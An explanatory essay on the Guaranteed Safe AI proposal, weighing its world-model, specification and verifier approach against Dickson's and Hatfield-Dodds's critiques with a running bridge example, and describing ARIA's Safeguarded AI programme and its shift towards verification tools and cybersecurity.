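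Logs help people find out what went wrong, but some researchers want to prove in advance that an AI system's actions will be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

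For Mill Bridge, the world model might relate traffic to stress in the steel. The specification might limit the chance of a collapse to one in a million per year. The verifier would have to show that the risk stays within that limit given the lorries the system allows.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software for bugs, but this didn't prove that the lander would reach the surface safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

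The problem is worse in biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person could require simulating the whole body for years. The modellers would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that scientists don't know what much of our genetic material does.

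### How the proponents reply

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a policy is provably safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The policy then stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the bridge model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong each day, the guarantee is about 97% for 30 days but only 69% for a year. Neither the formula nor any proof within the model can supply the 0.1% figure.

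They also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an AI system might have an accurate model that people can't read or check. Their most general argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

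Dickson says the proponents hope for guaranteed failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't depend on this, since the specification can allow for some probability of harm. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers may be able to show that a bridge carries at least 40 tonnes without knowing exactly what load would make it fail. Such a model doesn't need complete data on the bridge's initial state.

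It is hard to find a limit that is both safe and useful. "The bridge carries at least zero tonnes" is certainly true, but a bridge with that limit could not be opened to traffic. A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the idea that such useful limits are feasible "risible" and the whole approach "vaporware".

Ammann also recommends monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a safer backup if the observations don't match the model. On Mill Bridge, sensors could close the barrier if the deck bent more than expected. The same commenter likes monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless, which assumes that the guarantee is unconditional. When a proof depends on a model, there is good reason to monitor whether the model still fits, although sensors help only if they give enough warning.

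The history of bridges partly supports both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with imperfect models, but the low failure rate did not prove that any particular bridge would stand.

### Proving something narrower

In the comments on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter accepts that this could work for a program's own behaviour, such as proving that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet is much harder, because the proof would need a description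 of every way the program could cause harm.

Omohundro's proposal for machines that make DNA is on the easier side of this line. A biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The board would have to predict what a sequence does in the human body, but the proof wouldn't have to cover that. An equivalent for Mill Bridge is a barrier that provably stays shut for any lorry above the posted limit. Engineers would still have to choose the limit, and the scale that weighs the lorries would have to work.

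The largest programme based on these ideas has also changed direction. Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models improved so quickly that the agency dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised ones and chose to expand its tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million towards this work. Ammann also thought countries were less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

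The programme now focuses initially on cybersecurity, and in 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA's reasons for choosing cybersecurity include the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback in information technology. Much of Dickson's objection also does not apply to a firewall, because its rules and the data it handles are already digital.

One of the planned tools is a database that can require a proof before it accepts a new entry. Any theorem in it would be true if the proof checker and the axioms are sound. For Mill Bridge, such a database could require a proof that each approved lorry is within the recorded limit, but the limit itself would have to be an assumption. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions like this one. The programme is therefore also developing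 ways to help people examine them, for example by showing edge cases and counterexamples.
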